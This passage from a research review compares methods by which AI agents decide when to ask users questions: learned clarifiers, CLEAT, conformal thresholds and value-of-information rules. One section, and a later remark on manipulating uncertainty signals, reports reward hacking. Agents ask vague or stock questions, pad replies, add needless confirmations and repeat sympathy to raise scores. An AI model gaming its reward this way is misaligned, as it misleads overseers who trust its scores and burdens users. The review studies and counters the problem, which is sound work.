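On simulated shop and airline tasks, the trained clarifier asked 1.2 questions per task and raised average success across five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%, by the paper's figures. An untrained clarifier more than four times its size asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered success. The trained clarifier's gain is modest and came mostly from the 50 airline tasks. Weighting by the number of tasks (115 were shop tasks) reduces it to about 2.6 percentage points. One agent succeeded in only 18.0% of cases even with the user's full instructions from the start, compared with 15.4% without them, so missing information caused few of its failures.

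Deng and colleagues forced the agent to ask different numbers of questions. As the number increased, its success rose at first and then levelled off or fell, perhaps because the extra dialogue distracted it.

This clarifier also measures its own gain, which worked badly in CIGAsk. Deng and colleagues report that the clarifier's reward rose steadily in training, so the problem may depend on the task or on how much the model changes.

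### Paying only for a better result

An informative answer doesn't always change what the agent should do. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights by the same airline at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would tell the agent something about the user but wouldn't help it choose, while asking about an arrival deadline could.

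CLEAT, released in October, measures the value of a question by running the agent several times with the question and several times without it, each time from the same point in a conversation and with the same hidden goal. If the agent succeeds in four runs out of five with the question and three out of five without it, the question is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A reward for eventual success would instead credit the question with all four successes, just as the alert policy's reward credits an alert with any progress that follows.

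In the runs without the question, the agent can still ask something later, so the comparison measures what this question adds to the agent's usual behaviour. During training, the agent gets better both at using answers and at managing without them, which can change a question's value, so CLEAT keeps collecting new comparisons. A small model called the controller learns to predict the value of each candidate question. In use, it asks the candidate with the highest predicted value, but only if that value is above zero.

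With the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings that Huang and colleagues tested.

| Method | Travel planning | Airline service | Judging whether a request is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without training | 26.7% | 23.8% | 65.7% |
| Best method with a tuned threshold | 49.2% | 33.3% | 73.1% |
| Deng and colleagues' information gain | 43.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
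| Reward for the task result only | 42.3% | 24.3% | 66.1% |
| CLEAT | 63.7% | 35.0% | 84.0% |

The travel result is impressive, but in five of the ten settings CLEAT's lead over the next best method was smaller than the standard deviation across its three runs. In airline service, a tuned threshold did nearly as well. The clearest evidence for the idea itself comes from a version that chose which questions to try during training by information gain instead of predicted value. In airline and telecom service, this version scored 3.3 and 2.0 points lower than one with no guidance. Huang and colleagues suggest that informative questions may use up turns that the agent needs for the task.

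If the threshold is zero and the benchmark's score doesn't penalize questions, CLEAT will interrupt the user even for a predicted improvement of a tenth of a percentage point. A developer can account for the user's attention by subtracting a penalty from the result of each run in which the agent asks a question.

### Questions that collect reward without helping

Any reward given directly for asking questions can teach an agent to ask just to collect the reward, a problem called reward hacking. *InfoPO* (2026) describes how this can happen when the reward is for information. A broad question such as "Could you tell me more?" draws a long reply, which changes the model's predictions a lot but may contain nothing the task needs. *InfoPO* tests for this by comparing the rewards for broad questions and for questions about a specific detail, such as an order number, when the replies are equally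 long.

Li and colleagues and Deng and colleagues measure the gain against the right answer or the user's true goal, so agents aren't rewarded for getting irrelevant replies. But if the simulated user reveals everything in response to any question, a vague question still earns as much reward as a precise one. Deng and colleagues therefore trained with a strict simulated user that gives task details only when the question is specific and relevant.

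Agents that write software face similar difficulties. *Asking What Matters* (2026) rewards questions whose answers appear in the full specification of a task, while the agent sees only an incomplete version. An agent can earn this reward in full by asking about something the incomplete version already states, so the method penalizes questions whose answers the agent already has. It also penalizes questions that closely resemble others from the same training batch, because an agent can learn a few stock questions that suit almost any task. The reward and the two penalties have equal weight, so exploiting one tends to lower the score on another.

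Reward can also come from a language model that judges the quality of a conversation. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge learned to write long replies and add unnecessary clarifying questions and confirmations. A length penalty led to new tricks for raising the judge's score. The same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge, but it was too expensive to use for training.

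*Doctor-R1* (2025) trained a model to question patients and identified a risk that it would ask repetitive, safe questions to accumulate reward. The problem the paper observed was repeated expressions of sympathy, which raised the model's empathy score. Training used heavy penalties that override the other scores, and researchers read about 50 high-scoring conversations a day while it ran.

Rewards for the final result are harder to exploit in this way, because a question earns nothing unless the result improves. But they can give the agent too little to learn from, as happened with the household robot and the version of CIGAsk that used only the answer score. Ramrakhya and colleagues limited the risk of exploitation by rewarding at most *K* useful questions, for a total of 1 point, compared with 10 for completing the task.

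### What simulated users leave out

Almost all of these agents learned from simulated people who answer immediately, truthfully and as often as the agent asks. Li and colleagues got similar results when they replaced their simulated user, GPT-4o, with a smaller open model, but both simulators were cooperative and had full information about what the user wanted. A real person might not know which year's tax loss they need, or might change their mind after seeing the answer. Agents that never receive a wrong or confused reply in training have no reason to learn to check replies.

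Some of the training methods could not work directly with people. CLEAT compares several continuations from the same moment, but a person who has answered a question can't return to the state they were in before hearing it. In AskBench, one language model plays the user, awards the training points and marks the final test, so its blind spots affect all three. Zhao and colleagues found that other judges mostly agreed on which final answers were right, but the team checked the points for individual questions less thoroughly.

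Simulated users also don't get annoyed. The household robot receives the same 0.05 penalty for its eighth question about a cup as for its fourth, though by the eighth a real user might have lost patience and fetched the cup themselves. Berant and colleagues' model can respond to a higher penalty, but someone has to set it, and the paper leaves estimating penalties from people's behaviour to future work.

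The alert policy is the only one of these trained agents with a reported test on real people. Although it learned from simulated missions, it helped 20 real operators, who could respond late or ignore its alerts. Only 63% of its alerts led to help and progress.

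## Statistical guarantees and learned asking compared

Conformal prediction limits how often the agent's prediction set leaves out the right action. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for each question aims to minimize the total penalty for mistakes and questions, so a perfectly trained agent would follow the expected-cost rule. With the same confidence scores, a robot can act under one method and ask for help under the other.

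### The same instruction under both rules

Suppose calibration sets the confidence cut-off at 0.25 and each question to the user carries a penalty of 0.5. Under the conformal rule, the robot asks unless exactly one action passes the cut-off. Under the penalty rule, it asks when the chance of a mistake multiplied by the penalty for that mistake exceeds 0.5, assuming the user's answer identifies the correct action.

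| Confidence in the two leading actions | Cost of a mistake | Conformal rule | Expected loss from acting | Cost rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30 | 1 | Asks | 0.4 | Acts |
| 0.60, 0.30 | 20 | Asks | 8 | Asks |
| 0.90, 0.10 | 1 | Acts | 0.1 | Acts |
| 0.90, 0.10 | 20 | Acts | 2 | Asks |

When the scores are 0.60 and 0.30 and a mistake carries a loss of 1, the conformal rule makes the robot ask. Asking carries a loss of 0.5, slightly more than the expected loss of 0.4 from acting. The rule does worse when the scores are 0.90 and 0.10 and a mistake carries a loss of 20, because the robot then acts without asking, at an expected loss of 2. The developer could lower ε until the cut-off reached 0.10, but the robot would then ask just as readily when a mistake carries a loss of 1, unless dangerous instructions had their own cut-off.

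Now suppose the action with a confidence of 0.90 is right only 60% of the time. If a mistake costs 1 or 20, the cost rule still gives the right decision. But for any cost between 1.25 and 5, the robot acts when it should ask, so the rule no longer minimizes the total cost. If a mistake costs 4, for example, the robot calculates an expected loss of 0.4 and acts, while the true expected loss is 1.6, more than three times the cost of a question.

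The conformal guarantee still holds if the planner was already overconfident during calibration, because the calibration scores then include its mistakes. Suppose a tenth of the calibration cases have these scores, and in 40% of them the action that scored 0.10 is the right one. Those misses make up 4% of all cases and count toward the allowed error rate ε, so overall coverage still holds. But the robot acts alone in such cases and is wrong 40% of the time, which the guarantee allows. If every case were like this and ε were 0.15, the cut-off would fall to 0.10 and the robot would always ask. If the planner became overconfident only after calibration, for example because its provider replaced the model, the conformal guarantee would fail too.

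A developer can use the same labelled cases to correct the scores in the cost rule. If actions scored near 0.90 were right 60% of the time, the developer can use 0.60 in the rule instead. This takes more data than conformal prediction, because the developer has to estimate a success rate for each score level rather than a single cut-off. Reward training can have a similar effect without an explicit estimate. An agent that fails in 40% of such attempts during training will get more reward by asking when the penalty for a mistake is 4.

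### Data, guarantees and control over the error rate

| | Conformal cut-off | Reward-trained asking |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A few hundred labelled tasks like the user's | Thousands to millions of attempts, usually with simulated users |
| Guarantee | The right action is in the set at a chosen average rate | None |
| Changing the error rate later | Recompute the cut-off | Only indirectly, if the agent accepts a price per question |
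| Stakes | Only with separate cut-offs or a bounded loss | Yes, if the reward includes them |
| Choice of question | Limited to the options in the set | Yes |
| New conditions | The guarantee lapses without warning until someone recalibrates | The agent may misjudge without warning until someone retrains it |

Calibrating KnowNo took 400 labelled cases. Berant and colleagues trained their assistant on 1,776 questions from one benchmark, with at least 192 simulated conversations per question in each of three rounds, or about 340,000 conversations a round. The simulation still required human labels, because annotators first had to list each question's possible meanings and the correct answer to each.

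The best argument for conformal prediction is that a user can choose an acceptable failure rate and get it without trusting the planner or a simulated user. Changing the rate takes moments because the software only has to pick a different cut-off from the stored scores.

An agent that has learned when to ask can be tested on fresh labelled tasks, which gives an assurance similar to a statistical guarantee, but only for the error rate the agent already has. A user who wants a 5% error rate would need a different agent if this one doesn't meet it.

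Berant and colleagues' assistant partly addresses this objection, since the user can change the penalty for asking a question after training. As the penalty rose from 0 to 2 to 20, the assistant asked questions in 55%, 43%, and 18% of conversations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the penalties only in its prompt, asked more often as they rose, going from 24% to 50%. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, going from 34% to 22%, so newer models may need less training to respond to a penalty.

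Setting the penalty for asking does not directly set the failure rate, however. A developer could test the assistant at several penalties and choose the highest one that keeps failures within the user's limit. Conformal risk control would give this procedure a statistical guarantee if lowering the penalty never caused a new failure on any task. The assistant may not be that consistent. When raising the penalty from 0 to 20 changed the best decision about asking, the assistant made the correct change only 45% of the time on one benchmark and 62% on the other.

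### The value of a question

Value-of-information methods compute the cost rule directly when the agent is running. Let *V*(*b*) be the expected result of the best action under the agent's current beliefs *b* about what the user wants. For a question *q* with possible answers *y*,

value of *q* = sum over *y* of P(*y*) × *V*(beliefs after hearing *y*) − *V*(*b*).

The agent asks the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most, and acts if no question is worth its cost.

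Suppose the planner assigns a probability of 0.60 to the plastic bowl, 0.30 to the metal one and 0.10 to a ceramic one, and choosing the wrong bowl has a loss of 20. If the robot picks the plastic bowl without asking, its expected loss is 8. If it first asks "Is it the plastic one?", the answer is "yes" 60% of the time and the loss is zero. Otherwise, the metal bowl has a probability of 0.75, and picking it has an expected loss of 5. The question therefore reduces the expected loss from 8 to 2. Asking "Which bowl?" reduces it to zero. Asking "How long should I heat it?" doesn't reduce the expected loss from choosing the wrong bowl, however unsure the robot is about the time.

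A robot that sees only a prediction set can't weigh the risk of a mistake against the burden of asking a question, because the set leaves out the scores. It contains the plastic and metal bowls whether their scores are 0.60 and 0.30 or 0.46 and 0.44. Hullman and colleagues describe the relationship between coverage guarantees and a decision maker's goals as "murky" for people who use such sets, too.

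Dong and colleagues tested the value-of-information rule in a game where identifying an animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing a disease was worth 10. With the same penalty per question, the agent kept asking about the disease for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have stopped it. The table shows average scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash after subtracting the penalties for its questions. At each penalty level, it compares the rule with the best of several other methods, whose settings the team tuned separately for that level.

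| Price per question | Value of information | Best tuned rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asks) |

The method did better at low prices than at high ones. At a price of 0.20, its questions cost more than they gained, so it must have overestimated their value. The estimates depend on the model's stated probabilities, which were reasonably calibrated for animals but less so for diseases. The cost rule has the same weakness, as the overconfident planner showed. The agent also chose from a prepared list of questions, which is easier than writing its own.

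REVOIR, which does write its own questions, gives the strongest evidence against training an agent to ask, because it beat a fine-tuned agent while asking far fewer questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also compared REVOIR with two methods that use the same kind of beliefs about the user. One picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty most, and the other asks until uncertainty falls below a tuned threshold. With GPT-5.4-mini answering ambiguous questions, both were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Much of REVOIR's advantage therefore comes from ignoring uncertainty that doesn't affect the result.

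Reward training still has one advantage over these methods, which look only one question ahead. Suppose a bowl could belong on either of two shelves in either of two cupboards. The penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0.3 for each question. Asking about the cupboard raises the chance of success from 25% to 50%, a gain of 0.25, which is less than the penalty for asking, so REVOIR would act without asking. Asking about the cupboard and then the shelf raises the chance to 100%, a gain of 0.75 for a total penalty of 0.6. An agent trained on whole conversations can learn that asking both questions is worthwhile.

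An agent trained on results can also learn when it is too late to ask. Lin and colleagues point out that two situations can carry the same risk of failure when help is useful in only one of them. A threshold on risk alone treats both the same way. For example, a robot about to microwave a metal bowl and a robot that has just ruined one by microwaving it may both be likely to fail, but asking helps only before the microwave starts.

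### The closest existing comparisons

A search found no experiment that tests a conformal trigger and a reward-trained one on the same task. Researchers have mostly compared their methods with similar ones. In the CoFineLLM tests, both the method and its baselines used conformal prediction, and UPS was compared with EnsembleDAgger, which doesn't learn from rewards when to ask. Jiang and colleagues compared their reward-trained alerts with two score thresholds, but neither threshold had a statistical guarantee.

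*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared thresholds with reward training in 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and a robot arm. An agent trained on one version of a task faced a changed version, such as a larger maze, and could hand control to an expert at any step. The team had to choose the cut-off for the threshold methods without seeing the new conditions, so they trained a weaker copy of the agent and set the cut-off with the original agent acting as the expert.

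No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random at a tuned rate beat more sophisticated methods in several. This is a poor result for confidence thresholds in new conditions. Reward-trained policies did substantially better in ten environments, but they had trained in the changed environments with the expert present, so their results show what is achievable rather than what a developer could expect.

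The study's best evidence for learned asking is that, in 15 of the 19 environments, reward-trained policies given the scene itself did better than those given only the agent's internal signals, such as its action probabilities. An agent's confidence therefore leaves out information about when it needs help, and no confidence cut-off can recover it.

In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) obtained a result that favours thresholds. They compared language models that decided for themselves when to get help with a threshold that controls "missed support", meaning cases where the agent acts alone although help would have improved its result. They set the threshold's target to each model's own error rate, so the two methods differed only in how often they requested help.

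The test covered medical diagnosis, database questions, household planning and mathematics, with three models. In all 12 combinations of task and model, using a threshold on a score learned from feedback led to fewer help requests than letting the model decide when to ask. A threshold on the model's raw confidence was unreliable and sometimes led to far more requests. The models had received general training in using tools and asking questions, but not reward training on these tasks, so a specialized agent might do better. The help was also simulated, coming from a stronger model in the mathematics test, for example.

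### Giving the agent calibrated estimates

Developers can also combine the two approaches. CoFineLLM trains the planner to produce scores that suit the conformal step. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, February 2026) instead estimates the relevant probabilities separately and puts them in the agent's prompt. The agent then decides whether to gather more information or commit to an answer. In the paper's tests, the agent gathers information by searching or running code and never asks a person.

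The first test was a puzzle in which one of three boxes holds a prize. The agent can check a box, which shrinks the prize by a known factor, or commit to one. The best strategy is to commit when the likeliest box has a probability above that factor, and otherwise to check that box. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, followed this strategy in 94% of games when it received the probabilities and could reason first. Without the probabilities it did so in 23%, but no player could reliably find the best strategy without them. The 94% result is more useful because it shows that a small model can apply a rule for when to check once it has the probabilities.

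In a test on factual questions, the agent could answer from memory or take a penalty to search. The team asked the model for its confidence and corrected the reported values with a curve fitted to past cases, which cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029. A cost rule depends on such a correction, but the correction would hardly change a conformal prediction set. It raised the agent's average reward only slightly, from 0.283 to 0.293, compared with 0.213 for always searching and 0.226 for never searching.

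The comparison with reward training used a coding task. The agent had to read a data file whose format it could only guess from the file name, and it could test a guess, at a penalty, before running its code. A small separate network estimated the probability of each format.

| Agent | Average reward |
|---|---|
| No training, no estimates | 0.229 |
| No training, with estimates | 0.240 |
| Reward training, no estimates | 0.259 |
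| Reward training, with estimates | 0.268 |
| Reward training, with noisy estimates | 0.251 |
| Reward training, with confidently wrong estimates | 0.203 |

The agent trained without estimates always ran a test first, whatever the test cost, while the one trained with estimates adapted to the cost. But the gain from estimates was small and statistically significant at only two of four cost settings. With noisy estimates, the trained agent earned slightly less than with none, and with confidently wrong ones it did worse than an agent with no training.

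### Putting a threshold on a trained agent

A developer can also leave a trained agent unchanged and calibrate a cut-off on its scores. The developer has to calibrate on cases that the agent didn't train on and, as with UPS, recalibrate after every round of retraining. Questions that the agent asks of its own accord don't weaken the guarantee as long as the person answers correctly.

Training can make uncertainty scores less useful for deciding when to ask for help. Lin and colleagues note that rewarding an agent based on an uncertainty signal may teach it to manipulate the signal without fixing its errors. A cut-off on that signal would then lead to more questions.

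*ENCP* (2026) applied conformal prediction to trained agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. The ordinary method fell short of its coverage target for individual steps, but a version that normalizes scores within each episode met it. One of the agents completed 71.2% of episodes without help. The results don't show how much a real person's answers would raise that rate, because the help came from the simulator, which had the correct route and made no errors.

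Kiyani and colleagues' threshold doesn't need a calibration set, but it needs feedback during use. The agent always asks for help above the threshold and asks at random with a small probability μ below it, because it can only learn whether help would have mattered by getting it. Like ConformalDAgger, the method gives these rare requests extra weight when it updates the threshold.

The user therefore has to answer some questions that the agent doesn't expect to need, and the software must then check whether each answer improved the result. Most of the tests did this by comparing the agent's answers with a known correct one. The formal guarantee also tightens slowly. With μ at 0.1, even after 10,000 cases in which help would have mattered, it allows a missed-support rate about 20 percentage points above the target, at 95% confidence. But in the experiments, the rate settled close to the target.
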